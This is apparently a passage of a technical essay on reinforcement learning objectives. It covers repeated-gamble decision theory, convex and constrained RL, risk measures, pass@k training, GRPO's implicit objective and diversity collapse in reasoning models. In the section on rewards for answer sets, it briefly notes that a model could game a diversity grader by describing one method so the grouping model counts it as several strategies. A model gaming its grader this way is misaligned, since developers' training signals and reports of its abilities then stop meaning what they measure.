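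The owner who values the square root of her total return doesn't meet the condition. If she already has 4 parcels, policy A gives √9 = 3 and policy B gives ½ × √4 + ½ × √16 = 3, so she is indifferent. With fewer than 4 she prefers A, and with more than 4 she prefers B. So she can choose A for one run and B for a hundred without being inconsistent.

Samuelson also distinguished adding risks from subdividing them:

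| | Expected gain | Standard deviation | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bet of $200 against $100 | $50 | $150 | $100 |
| A hundred such bets | $5,000 | $1,500 | $10,000 |
| A hundred bets of $2 against $1 | $50 | $15 | $100 |

Samuelson thought his colleague should have asked for the hundred small bets, which have the same expected gain as the single bet and a tenth of its standard deviation. Likewise, insuring more ships doesn't reduce an insurance company's total risk, but each owner's risk falls if more owners share the same ships. Lippman and Mamer work out how large such a syndicate has to be before a risk-averse investor will join. A training objective divides the total return by the number of episodes, which looks like subdividing the risk. But an owner who bears the consequences of every run still faces the total unless other people share it.

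Samuelson showed that always choosing the option more likely to leave you better off leads to cycles, so the colleague can't defend himself by appealing to that rule. Suppose X has a 51% chance of a small gain and otherwise gives a large loss, Y gives nothing, and Z has a 51% chance of a small loss and otherwise gives a large gain. The rule ranks X above Y and Y above Z. But if X and Z are independent, Z is better than X about 74% of the time, so the rule also ranks Z above X.

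### When a long series becomes acceptable

Later economists asked how often Samuelson's condition holds. *Adding Risks* (Ross, 1999) finds that accepting a long series of good bets while rejecting each bet on its own is consistent with expected utility theory and "quite usual". Roughly, this requires that the utility lost through bad results be limited and that the utility gained through good results have no upper limit. *When to Accept a Sequence of Gambles that Follows a Large Deviation Principle* (Hammarlid, 2002) derives related conditions and calculates how many bets are needed.

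Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, finds nearly the opposite for people who become more willing to take a bet of fixed size as they get richer. He finds that such people generally need more wealth to accept more bets. With utility −1/W, where W is wealth, a person needs at least $401 to accept one bet that wins $200 or loses $100, and at least $1,103 to accept eleven. The expected gain grows in proportion to the number of bets, but so does the largest possible loss, and this utility function falls without limit as wealth approaches zero.

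The square-root owner also becomes more willing to take risks as her total grows, but three runs are enough to make her switch to B. The results differ because Whelan keeps a person's starting wealth fixed, while each additional run in the robot example adds a sure return of 5 under policy A. The owner will therefore accept more risk in a longer series.

In *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson considers whether making many decisions over a lifetime makes risk aversion pointless. In the paper's example, one option cures one person of blindness for certain, and the other has a 1% chance of curing 101 people. For someone whose utility is the square root of the number cured, the safe option is better for any series of up to 2,540 such choices. With the utility function ln(v + 1), where v is the number cured, the risky option needs at least 5,060 repetitions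 to become better. With an exponential utility function, such as 1 − e⁻ᵛ, the risky option never becomes better.

Wilkinson also states a theorem that a long enough series always leads to the ranking by expected value if the chooser's absolute risk aversion strictly rises or strictly falls with v. (Absolute risk aversion, −u″/u′, measures how strongly she avoids a bet of fixed size.) This is too broad, as shown by the utility function u(v) = v − e⁻ᵛ, whose absolute risk aversion strictly falls, and a coin toss that adds 2 to v or subtracts 1. If she starts at v = 0, where her utility is −1, one toss has an expected utility of −0.93, two have −1.04 and three have −1.40. Each toss after the first lowers expected utility, because it raises the expected value of v by ½ but the expected value of e⁻ᵛ by 43%. A limit on how bad losses can be, of the kind Ross requires, rules out this example.

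Even when a long series of decisions favours the option with the higher expected value, a single decision with very high stakes can outweigh the rest. Wilkinson shows that for a chooser with a square-root utility function, no fixed number of later bets is enough to make her risk-neutral about every bet she could face now. If a policy makes thousands of routine decisions and a few that could cause a disaster, having many routine decisions may justify averaging over those, but it doesn't justify averaging over the dangerous ones.

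The colleague could also reject expected utility theory. Chew and Epstein (1987), in *The rationality of accepting compounds of unattractive gambles*, show that more general theories allow a risk-averse person to refuse a single bet at every level of wealth and still accept many. Buchak's theory, which also allows the Allais choices, is an example. Suppose utility is linear in money and the risk function is r(p) = p². The single bet is worth −100 + ¼ × 300 = −$25, so the colleague refuses it. A hundred bets together are worth about $4,150, because the total is very likely to be a large gain.

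Stefánsson identifies the premise that such a person rejects as event-wise dominance, the principle that if you would prefer one option to another whichever of several events occurred, you should prefer it before you know which will occur. In the proof, the events are the possible results of the first 99 tosses, which leave the last toss undecided. If the hundredth bet wins, a hundred bets turn out better than 99, so the colleague can reject the premise without choosing an option that is worse in every possible state of the world.

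Rejecting it has a drawback. As Stefánsson notes, the colleague's decision about one bet can then depend on whether he considers it alone or together with all the bets he will face in his life. Designers with such preferences would similarly have to decide whether to evaluate one episode or an entire deployment. If they simply average utilities one episode at a time, they have chosen the single episode without giving a reason.

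### Maximising growth

Another argument against averaging starts with bets whose results multiply. Suppose we can repeatedly bet a fraction of our wealth on a coin toss that pays twice the stake on heads and loses it on tails.

| Fraction staked each time | Expected growth factor per toss | Long-run growth factor per toss |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.125 | 1.061 |
| 50% | 1.25 | 1 |
| 100% | 1.5 | 0 |

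The expected growth factor averages the two results of one toss. For example, staking half our wealth multiplies it by 2 or by ½, an average of 1.25. But over many tosses, heads and tails come up about equally often, and doubling our wealth and then halving it leaves it unchanged. Staking everything gives the highest expected wealth, although a single tail leaves us with nothing.

A process is ergodic, as the term is used here, if the average over time in one long run equals the average over many parallel runs at one moment. Wealth in this example is not ergodic. The physicist Ole Peters and other proponents of "ergodicity economics" argue that a person lives through only one sequence and should therefore maximise the long-run growth rate of her wealth rather than its expected value. In this example, that means staking 25% of her wealth on each toss, which gives a median result of about $36,000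 after 100 tosses if she starts with $100.

The growth rate that such a person maximises is the expected logarithm of the growth factor. Over n tosses, the expected logarithm of final wealth is the logarithm of initial wealth plus n times this rate. Maximising growth in these bets therefore leads to the same choices as maximising expected logarithmic utility. The argument gives a reason for using the logarithm, but the resulting rule still maximises expected utility.

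That reason also depends on how results accumulate. *Distinguishing Risk Preferences using Repeated Gambles* (2023) draws on John Kelly's work to conclude that in the long run, people with logarithmic utility should do best when gains and losses multiply, while those with linear utility should do best when they add. By this argument, the robot should maximise its average return if its environment resets between episodes and the returns add up. A trading program that reinvests its profits from one run in the next should instead maximise the average logarithm of its wealth.

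Someone with a different utility function need not accept the advice. If her utility is the square root of final wealth, she should stake 50% at every toss. After 100 tosses from $100, this gives an expected utility of about 3,610, compared with about 850 for staking 25%. Someone who stakes 25% has a 96% chance of ending up richer than her, but in the remaining cases she can be ahead by an enormous amount. Samuelson's point about the lunch bet applies here too, since a strategy can be very likely to end up ahead and still have the lower expected utility. Proponents of maximising growth can reply that nobody should give so much weight to unlikely fortunes, but that is a claim about what people should value, which the mathematics of repeated bets doesn't establish.

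### The utility of an average and the average of utilities

A designer can mistakenly apply a utility function to the average return instead of to each episode's return. For policy B, the square root of the expected return is √6 ≈ 2.45, while the expected square root of the return is 1.73. Policy B ranks above A by the first measure, just as it does by expected return. Applying an increasing function to the average doesn't change how any two policies rank, so it can't make an agent cautious.

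With several returns, the function also determines how they trade off. Suppose a robot delivers parcels to two buildings, and its owner values the square root of the product of the numbers delivered to each. Under one policy, the robot chooses a building at random each morning and delivers 6 parcels there and none to the other. Under another, it serves both buildings but loses time travelling, so each gets 2 parcels.

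| Policy | Utility of the expected deliveries | Expected utility of one day |
|---|---|---|
| One building at random | √(3 × 3) = 3 | 0 |
| Both buildings | √(2 × 2) = 2 | 2 |

Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning call the first criterion "scalarised expected returns" and the second "expected scalarised returns". The first is reasonable if the owner cares only about each building's average over a year, because a new random choice every day will bring both averages close to 3. The second is right if a day is spoiled whenever one building gets no deliveries.

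### One trial or infinitely many

The same difference arises when a goal concerns how an agent divides its time among states. An ordinary undiscounted return is the sum of each state's reward multiplied by the number of visits to it, so the expected return depends only on the expected visits. Other goals aren't linear in the visits, such as exploring by spreading time evenly among states or imitating an expert by matching its division of time.

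Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* that researchers usually apply the goal's function to the expected division of time. This is correct if the agent has infinitely many trials and the goal concerns all of them together. If the agent has only one trial, we should apply the function to the division of time in that trial and then take the expectation.

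A robot patrols two rooms for four time steps and should divide its time evenly between them. We can measure evenness by entropy, which is 0 if the robot spends all its time in one room and 1 bit if it spends half in each.

| Policy | Entropy of the expected division | Expected entropy in one run |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin once and stay in that room | 1 | 0 |
| Toss a coin at every step | 1 | 0.78 |
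| Alternate between the rooms | 1 | 1 |

The usual objective rates all three policies as perfect, but under the first, one room remains unguarded for the whole of every run.

The usual objective also violates the independence axiom. Staying in the left room and staying in the right room are equally bad, so by the axiom a coin toss between them should be just as bad. But the usual objective gives the coin toss the highest possible score. The single-trial objective satisfies the axiom because it is the expected utility of a run.

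Mutti and colleagues find that the objectives for finite and infinite trials agree for ordinary returns, and for ordinary returns with a linear constraint. They can disagree for imitation, exploration, aversion to risk and the discovery of diverse skills. With n trials, the loss from using the infinite version is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

4LT √(2S log(4T/δ) / n),

where T is the length of an episode, S is the number of states and L limits how fast the goal's function can change. Halving this bound takes four times as many trials. Since it is only an upper bound, it doesn't show that the loss is large in any particular task.

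Mutti and colleagues compared the best single-trial policy with the best infinite-trial policy in three very small environments, over 1,000 runs each. In the exploration task, the single-trial policy divided six steps evenly among the states in every run, while the infinite-trial policy chose at random and sometimes divided them unevenly. In the imitation task, only the single-trial policy always matched the expert's division of one third to two thirds. In a task about safe and risky investments, the single-trial policy did significantly better by adapting to earlier results. These results show that the error from using the infinite-trial objective for a single trial can be substantial in simple environments, but they don't establish how common it is in large ones.

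The single-trial policies needed a record of what had happened earlier in the run. The state could include the entire history, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. With three states and 20 steps, there are about 3.5 billion sequences of states. A smaller record is often enough. If only the time spent in each state matters, the agent needs to know its current state and how many times it has visited each one, and 20 visits can be divided among three states in 231 ways.

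### Limits that apply on average

A constrained goal, which maximises one expected return while limiting another, can violate the independence axiom. In the earlier example about speed and safety, an unsafe option became acceptable when mixed with a very safe one, because their average met the limit.

Bowling and colleagues say that constrained goals can also violate continuity. Suppose a slow, safe run is better than staying at the depot, which is also safe, and staying is better than a fast run that breaks the limit. If both safe options are exactly at the limit, any chance of the fast run brings the expected safety score below it, so no mixture of the slow and fast runs is exactly as good as staying. In Bowling and colleagues' own example, the third option actually meets the limit, but the example works if that option is replaced with one that doesn't.

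A common fix is to add a suitably weighted safety reward to the main reward. Szepesvári's blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) shows why this can fail. In a version of its example, a robot starts on the left side of a road with probability 0.8 and on the right side otherwise. Starting on the right earns 1 for speed and 1 for safety. From the left, the robot can stay and earn nothing, or cross and earn 1 for speed and −1 for safety. The expected safety score must be at least 0.

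| Choice on the left side | Expected speed | Expected safety |
|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Cross a quarter of the time | 0.4 | 0 |
| Always cross | 1 | −0.6 |

Crossing a quarter of the time is the best policy that meets the limit. If the safety reward has weight λ, crossing adds 1 − λ to the total and staying adds 0. An agent that maximises the total always crosses if λ is below 1 and never crosses if λ is above 1. If λ is exactly 1, every policy scores the same, including those that break the limit. So no fixed weight reliably leads the agent to the best policy. The post instead describes adjusting the weight and the policy together during training, with the weight changing faster.

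The best probability of crossing also depends on how often the robot starts on the left, so a policy that meets the limit in training may not meet it elsewhere. And the limit applies only to the average. In this example, a fifth of all runs include a crossing with a safety score of −1, and the safe runs that start on the right offset them. Offsetting may be acceptable if the score measures a fleet's total emissions. But if a score of −1 means hitting a pedestrian, the designers probably want to limit the chance of that happening in any run, or to set a much larger penalty.

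### Penalties for risk

Designers who care about how much returns vary might subtract a multiple of the variance from the average return. In the earlier example, an agent receives a reward of 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If that multiple is above 2, the agent does best by choosing the opposite of the first reward, even though this means turning down a second reward of 1 when the first was 1.

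That advice is hard to defend if more return is always better. Refusing the reward makes the good runs worse without improving the bad ones. A variance penalty applies to unusually good results as well as unusually bad ones. Refusing can't be optimal under any increasing utility function, because taking the second reward raises the return whatever the first one was.

An increasing utility function can still make the best choice depend on earlier luck. The owner who values the square root of the total should switch from the ramp to the lift once she has more than 4 parcels. An agent can learn this only if its state includes its return so far.

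With exponential utility, an agent doesn't need a record of its return from earlier steps. Since e⁻⁽ʷ⁺ˣ⁾ = e⁻ʷ × e⁻ˣ, an earlier return of w multiplies the differences in expected utility between later options by the same positive number, which doesn't change which option is best. For the same reason, as in Wilkinson's result, the better of two options stays better if the choice is repeated any number of times with independent results.

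Another measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst fraction α of results. Mutti and colleagues used it in their investment task with α = 0.4. In the example with the ramp and the lift, the worst 40% of policy B's returns are all 0, so its CVaR is 0, while policy A's is 5. B ranks higher only if α is above 6/7. CVaR never rewards an agent for making a good run worse. But like Buchak's theory, it weights each result by its rank among the possible results, so it can violate the independence axiom. It also makes training less efficient if the algorithm learns only from the worst runs, because with α = 0.1 it would learn from only ten episodes in a hundred.

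For some goals, variation between runs is an advantage. If a hospital needs at least 10 parcels in one run and the robot can try several times, policy B is better than policy A, because B delivers enough in half of its runs and A never does. Variation also helps when a program writes several solutions to a problem and one correct solution is enough. Pass@k measures how often at least one of k solutions is correct.

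## Scoring several attempts together instead of adding their rewards

A programmer who asks a language model for four versions of a function needs only one that passes her tests. Once she has it, another correct version is worth nothing to her, so the attempts are substitutes. If training adds a reward of 1 for each correct attempt, four correct answers to one problem get the same total reward as one correct answer to each of four problems, even though the programmer would much rather have the latter.

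### Pass@k for independent attempts

Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

The expected sum of the rewards is kp. For two attempts, this is 2p, while pass@2 is 2p − p². The difference, p², is the probability that both attempts succeed, a case that the sum counts twice.

The table compares two policies on two tasks.

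| Policy | Success on task 1 | Success on task 2 | Average reward | Average pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Generalist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.94 |

Training on the average reward doesn't favour either policy, but someone with four attempts should choose the generalist.

A model that can't distinguish the tasks may have to use one of these policies. Suppose half the users who type "sort these files by date" want the newest file first, and the other half want the oldest first. A model that always puts the newest first satisfies half of them, however often they retry, while one that picks the order at random on each attempt satisfies 94% within four attempts.

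We have to calculate pass@k for each task before averaging over tasks. Putting the average success rate of 0.5 into the formula would give 0.94 for the specialist too. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) notes that this shortcut gives an upper bound on pass@k.

To estimate pass@k for one task, we can sample n answers, count the c correct ones and calculate the share of all possible groups of k answers that include at least one correct answer. If 2 of 16 answers are correct, 1,001 of the 1,820 possible groups of four contain no correct answer, so the estimate of pass@4 is 0.45. This method is right on average. Using 2/16 as p in the formula gives 0.41, and estimates made that way are too low on average.

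### The weight on easy and hard tasks

Training changes a model's parameters in small steps along the gradient, the direction in which the objective rises fastest. Write ∇p for the gradient of the success rate on one task. By the chain rule,

∇pass@k = k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ ∇p.

An additional success matters only if the other k − 1 attempts fail, which has probability (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹. The factor k appears because any of the k attempts could be the one that succeeds.

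Ordinary training gives every task a weight of 1. Training for pass@8 gives a weight of about 7.5 to a task that the model solves 1% of the time and 0.06 to one that it solves half the time. Tasks with a success rate below about 26% gain weight, and the others lose it. With pass@4, raising a task's success rate from 0.1 to 0.2 adds about 0.25 to the score, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds less than 0.002, though both changes add 0.1 to the task's average reward.

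A high weight doesn't help with a task the model never solves, because training then has no correct answer to reinforce. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, stress that no choice of algorithm removes this limit.

With independent attempts, the only way to raise pass@k on a single task is to raise p, and the gradients of the two point in the same direction. The objective therefore doesn't reward variety for its own sake, but it can favour variety when one set of parameters has to handle several tasks, as in the file-sorting example.

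### What GRPO maximises

With rewards of 0 and 1, the GRPO algorithm from the earlier discussion of normalised rewards works as follows:

1. Sample a group of answers to one task and check each answer. Suppose two of eight are correct.
2. Calculate the mean reward, 0.25, and the standard deviation, √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.43.
3. Subtract the mean from each reward and divide by the standard deviation. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58.
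4. Make each answer more or less likely in proportion to its advantage. The original algorithm also divides by the answer's length and limits the size of each update.
5. Do the same for other tasks and average the updates.

If seven of the eight answers are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of 0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group.

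To find the objective behind these steps, leave aside the length term and the limit on updates. Changing each answer's log-probability in proportion to its reward follows ∇p on average. In a large group, subtracting the mean leaves this average direction unchanged, since the probabilities of all answers must still add up to 1. The standard deviation of a reward that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise is √(p(1 − p)). Dividing by it gives an average update of

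∇p / √(p(1 − p)).

The derivative of 2·arcsin(√p) with respect to p is 1/√(p(1 − p)), so this is the gradient of 2·arcsin(√p). Davis and Recht show that GRPO therefore replaces the objective p on each task with 2·arcsin(√p), though it still adds these transformed success rates over tasks.

They also show that training only on the model's correct answers, weighted equally, comes close to maximising log p. The table gives each objective's weight on ∇p.

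| Objective for each task | p = 1% | p = 10% | p = 50% | p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| pass@8 | 7.5 | 3.8 | 0.06 | 0.0000008 |
| 2·arcsin(√p) | 10.1 | 3.3 | 2 | 3.3 |
| log p | 100 | 10 | 2 | 1.1 |

Only the ratios within a row matter, because multiplying a whole row by a constant has the same effect as changing the training step size. GRPO gives extra weight to both very hard and very easy tasks, whereas pass@8 gives almost no weight to the easy ones.

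GRPO's transformation can change which policy ranks higher. A policy that solves each of two tasks 70% of the time has a higher average success rate than one that solves them 99% and 39% of the time, but its average of 2·arcsin(√p) is lower, at 1.98 compared with 2.15. Pass@8 ranks the first policy higher, as the plain average does, because that policy almost never fails eight times in a row.

The transformation is weaker in small groups. If a task has a 1% success rate, all eight answers in a group of eight are wrong 92% of the time. Davis and Recht's formula for finite groups then gives the task a weight of about 2.6 instead of 10.1. A task with a 50% success rate gets a weight of about 1.9.

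### The dispute over the standard deviation

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue for removing the division. They call its effect a difficulty bias, because tasks that are nearly always or nearly never solved get more weight for no stated reason. Developers in other areas of reinforcement learning usually normalise over a whole batch, which rescales every task equally.

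This bias is hard to defend if users make one attempt each. Under GRPO's objective, raising a task's success rate from 98% to 99% counts about four times as much as raising it from 50% to 51%, although either gain satisfies one more user in a hundred. If users make several attempts, there is a reason to give hard tasks extra weight, but not easy ones.

The experiment in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* doesn't isolate this effect, because its method, Dr. GRPO, removes two divisions, one by the standard deviation and one by answer length. Dividing by length makes the penalty per word smaller for longer wrong answers. Training Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH problems with Dr. GRPO made wrong answers much shorter while preserving accuracy. Removing the division by length could account for the shorter answers by itself.

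One reason to keep the division is that it may make training work better, even if nobody would choose 2·arcsin(√p) as a goal. In the earlier tool-calling experiment, the model produced no correctly formatted outputs without it, but that task combined two rewards, so the formula for a single reward of 0 or 1 doesn't directly apply. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for leaving the division out. It compared several algorithms for training a model on competition mathematics. RLOO, which subtracts the average of the other answers without dividing, ended 1.3 percentage points ahead of GRPO in single-attempt accuracy.

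Another argument starts from log p. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the expansion

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …].

Each term (1 − p)ᵏ is the chance that k attempts all fail. The gradient of log p is therefore the gradient of pass@1, plus half that of pass@2, plus a third of that of pass@3, and so on. Ordinary training keeps only the first term. In practice, the method samples N answers and averages the updates from only the correct ones. According to *RL2ML* (2026), this gives an unbiased estimate of the same sum of gradients, cut off at pass@N. The argument supports GRPO's extra weight on hard tasks but not its extra weight on easy ones.

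Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these transformations to p, and they point out that log p can be naturally interpreted as a likelihood only if a question has a single correct answer. They also think the choice matters less than the dispute suggests. If a model can learn to solve every task with certainty, doing so maximises all four objectives in the table. The choice affects the final policy when the model can't and has to trade one task against another.

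### Experiments that train on pass@k

*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) derives rewards that make an ordinary algorithm follow the gradient of pass@k. With n sampled answers, each correct answer gets k/n. A wrong answer gets k/n times the chance that k − 1 other answers, drawn at random from the sample, include a correct one. With 16 answers, 2 of them correct, and k = 4, a correct answer gets 0.25 and a wrong one 0.09. If 12 are correct, a correct answer still gets 0.25 but a wrong one gets 0.249, so the model learns almost nothing from the difference.

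They trained Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B with 16 answers per task and tested them on held-out problems. The table shows averages over three runs.

| Model and tasks | Pass@1, ordinary training | Pass@1, pass@8 training | Pass@8, ordinary training | Pass@8, pass@8 training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, MATH | 22.2% | 20.7% | 37.1% | 42.6% |
| Llama, MATH | 51.2% | 48.6% | 55.4% | 59.0% |
| Gemma, coding | 37.7% | 35.8% | 55.1% | 65.6% |
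| Llama, coding | 67.4% | 63.6% | 71.1% | 76.8% |

Training on pass@8 raised pass@8 by 4 to 10 points and lowered pass@1 by 2 to 4 points. The models generally did best at a given number of attempts when training used that number or the nearest one available.

On an easy subset of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, ordinary training stalled, leaving Gemma with a pass@1 of 2% and a pass@16 of 8%. Training on pass@8 raised these figures to 27% and 45%. The model trained on pass@8 found at least one solution to 84% of the puzzles during training, compared with 12% under ordinary training. Walder and Karkhanis also tried training with k = 8 for 1,500 steps and then switching to k = 1. The resulting model had a higher pass@k than the ordinarily trained model for every k above 1, and its pass@1 was no lower.

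In *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025) report a similar benefit from this order. They trained Qwen2.5 models on Enigmata, a collection of logic and number puzzles.

| Training | 7B model, pass@1 | 7B model, pass@k | 32B model, pass@1 | 32B model, pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 10.1% | 10.9% | 21.6% |
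| Ordinary | 12.9% | 21.3% | 45.2% | 56.0% |
| Pass@k | 17.9% | 29.8% | 44.5% | 57.4% |
| Pass@k, then ordinary | 30.8% | 40.6% | 46.8% | 57.9% |

The smaller model gained far more than the larger one. Much of its final improvement came from cryptography puzzles, where its pass@1 rose from 14% to 97% in the last stage. The 32B model had already reached 96% on these puzzles with ordinary training.

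Pass@k training slightly lowered pass@1 in some of Chen and colleagues' results, although they conclude that it does no harm. The 32B model and Seed1.5-VL-Small, a model that reasons about images, each scored 0.7 points lower than with ordinary training. In both cases, a final stage of ordinary training more than made up the loss.

Another experiment tested whether the benefit came simply from rewarding some wrong answers. Giving a positive reward to 10%, 30% or 50% of wrong answers at random made the model worse, and more so at higher percentages. In pass@k training, a wrong answer's reward depends on how often the other attempts succeed, so it systematically changes the balance between tasks.

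Barakat and colleagues found a clearer decline in pass@1. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct on pass@8 for 500 steps in five runs and tested it on 500 held-out MATH problems. Pass@8 rose from 83.8% to 85.5%, but pass@1 fell from 70.1% to 67.7%.

The two gradients point in the same direction on every task, but they can conflict when training adds them over tasks. Suppose an update raises the success rate on a hard task from 5% to 6% and lowers it on an easy task from 90% to 88%. The average success rate falls by half a percentage point. But pass@8 rises by about 5 points on the hard task and hardly changes on the easy one, so its average goes up. Barakat and colleagues call this negative interference between prompts. In their runs, the combined gradients of pass@1 and pass@8 pointed in slightly similar directions at the start but conflicted by step 125.

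Pass@k training may help single attempts mainly when ordinary training is stuck on hard tasks, which would explain these results. It raised pass@1 on the ARC puzzles and for the 7B model on Enigmata, where ordinary training had achieved little. It lowered pass@1 where ordinary training, or the starting model, was already doing fairly well. However, the experiments differ in too many other ways to establish this explanation.

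### Rewards for a set of answers

Pass@k assumes that the model makes each attempt independently. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) instead trains a model to write several different answers in one response and rewards it based on how many are correct. If only one correct answer exists, this reward is equivalent to pass@k for the set. But the formula 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ no longer applies, because the model can avoid repeating itself. In the file-sorting example, two independent attempts have a 75% chance of including the order the user wants, while a response that offers both orders always includes it.

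If a question has several correct answers, such as the possible causes of a fault, the reward increases with each distinct correct answer. The values of the answers add, provided the user wants the whole list. A separate reward for format discourages the model from repeating an answer.

Other researchers reward variety directly. *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) scores a set of attempts on both success and diversity and gives every attempt in the set the same advantage. An unusual attempt can therefore become more likely even if it fails. This differs from pass@k, where the average update on a single task depends only on how it changes the success rate. *Poly-EPO* (2026) applies the idea to reasoning models and uses a language model to group answers by strategy. It reports better performance when the model has several attempts, but acknowledges that training may exploit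 errors in the grouping. A model could learn to describe one method in ways that the grouping model mistakes for different strategies.

### Whether ordinary training reduces diversity

A model's average success rate can rise while its pass@k falls. Suppose a model solves each of ten problems 20% of the time. With 256 attempts at each, it's almost certain to solve them all. If training raises its success rate to 90% on five of the problems and lowers it to 0 on the others, the average rises from 20% to 45%, but pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

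Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the original 32B model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily declined.

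With so many attempts, a model might reach the right number by faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read each model's solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. The original model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The programming results are also hard to explain by luck, because a program has to pass a set of tests.

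They also made the trained model's output more random, until it varied as much as the original's. This improved its pass@k slightly but didn't close the gap, so the loss of randomness explains only part of it. They conclude from these and other tests that current training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but doesn't teach it new kinds of reasoning.

The evidence that pass@k falls at large k is stronger than the evidence for that conclusion. Some problems may become solvable while more become unsolvable, and an average shows only the net change. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found changes in both directions. The researchers then restricted updates to problems with a particular number of successes in eight attempts. Training on problems with no successes raised pass@256 above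 the original model's on both benchmarks, while training on problems with more successes could lower it. (A model that solves a problem 10% of the time will still fail eight times in a row 43% of the time, so later attempts may succeed.) By this account, much of the damage comes from continuing to train on problems the model can already solve. *POPE* (2026) likewise describes a competition between problems that already yield rewards and new ones.

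*Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) reports a clearer gain in a model that solves mazes shown as pictures. On mazes of five or more steps, the original model didn't succeed even with 512 attempts. After training, the model could handle mazes of about six steps, up from two. The paper concludes from the original model's failures that it had no valid solutions at all, which is too strong, because 512 failures on any one maze are still compatible with a success rate of about 0.5%. But a user with a few hundred attempts would notice the improvement.

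*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that early training concentrates on answers that already succeed, which may narrow the range of solvable problems, and that longer training can widen it again. Yue and colleagues saw pass@256 decline throughout their run, but it may not have reached the second stage because it was too short or used too many updates on easy problems.

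The loss also matters less to someone who makes only a few attempts. Yue and colleagues found that the trained models did better at small k. They use pass@256 to measure which problems a model can solve at all, and they don't present it as a measure of practical usefulness.

### When to add the rewards of attempts

Adding the rewards is right if each attempt serves a different person, or if the user will see only one answer. In both cases, a success on one attempt doesn't reduce the value of a success on another. Barakat and colleagues point out that many systems have no time or money for repeated attempts, and that others need a good first answer in case the retries fail.

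Adding the rewards is also right if nobody can tell which attempt succeeded. Pass@k counts a set as a success when it contains a correct answer, but the user benefits only if she can find it. The programmer can use her tests to find it, but someone who asks for medical advice and gets eight conflicting answers may have to pick one at random, and then her chance of a correct answer is just p. If the checker is imperfect, developers should measure how often the answer the system selects is correct, and train on that if they can.

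Adding rewards is sometimes harmless even though the attempts are substitutes. If the model's success rate p is far below 1/k on every task, two successes in the same set are rare and pass@k is close to kp. With p = 0.001 and k = 8, pass@k is 0.00797 and kp is 0.008. Adding is also harmless if there is only one task, because p and pass@k then rank all policies in the same order.

Suppose a user keeps trying until she succeeds and pays for every attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, she needs 1/p attempts on average. If the model solves each of two tasks half the time, that is 2 attempts per task. If it solves one 90% of the time and the other 10%, she needs about 5.6 attempts per task on average, although the average success rate is still 50%. Neither a plain sum nor pass@k fits this user. To keep her costs down, developers should train the model to minimise the expected number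 of attempts, which gives even more weight to hard tasks than log p does.

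## Effects between episodes and what the trained policy comes to prefer

Averaging returns over episodes treats each episode as separate. That is correct if the engineers restart the environment in the same way every time. If something carries over between episodes, an action can lower one episode's return and raise the next one's. Whether training reinforces such an action depends on how the algorithm compares episodes.

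### A present loss for a later gain

Suppose the engineers bring the delivery robot back to its depot after each episode but leave the depot as it is. An episode that starts in an untidy depot has a return of 7. The robot can tidy up before it leaves, which lowers the return of that episode by 0.5 and raises the return of the next one by 1.

| Behaviour | First episode | Second episode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
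| Never tidies | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| Tidies in the first episode only | 6.5 | 8 | 14.5 |
| Tidies in both | 6.5 | 7.5 | 14 |

Over a long series, a robot that always tidies averages almost 7.5 per episode, compared with 7 for one that never does. Four training arrangements treat this behaviour differently:

- If the algorithm credits each action only with the return of its own episode, and compares episodes that started alike, tidying loses 0.5 and becomes less likely.
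- If it credits actions in the first episode with the total of both, tidying there gains 0.5. The two episodes are then really one longer episode.
- If the engineers train several robots, each with its own depot, and copy whichever did best in the latest episode, they favour tidying. In the second episode, a robot that always tidies scores 7.5 and one that never does scores 7.
- If the algorithm averages the returns that followed each action and ignores the state of the depot, the result depends on habit. Let q be the probability that the robot did the same thing in the previous episode. Tidying then averages 6.5 + q and not tidying averages 8 − q, so tidying looks better when q is above 0.75.

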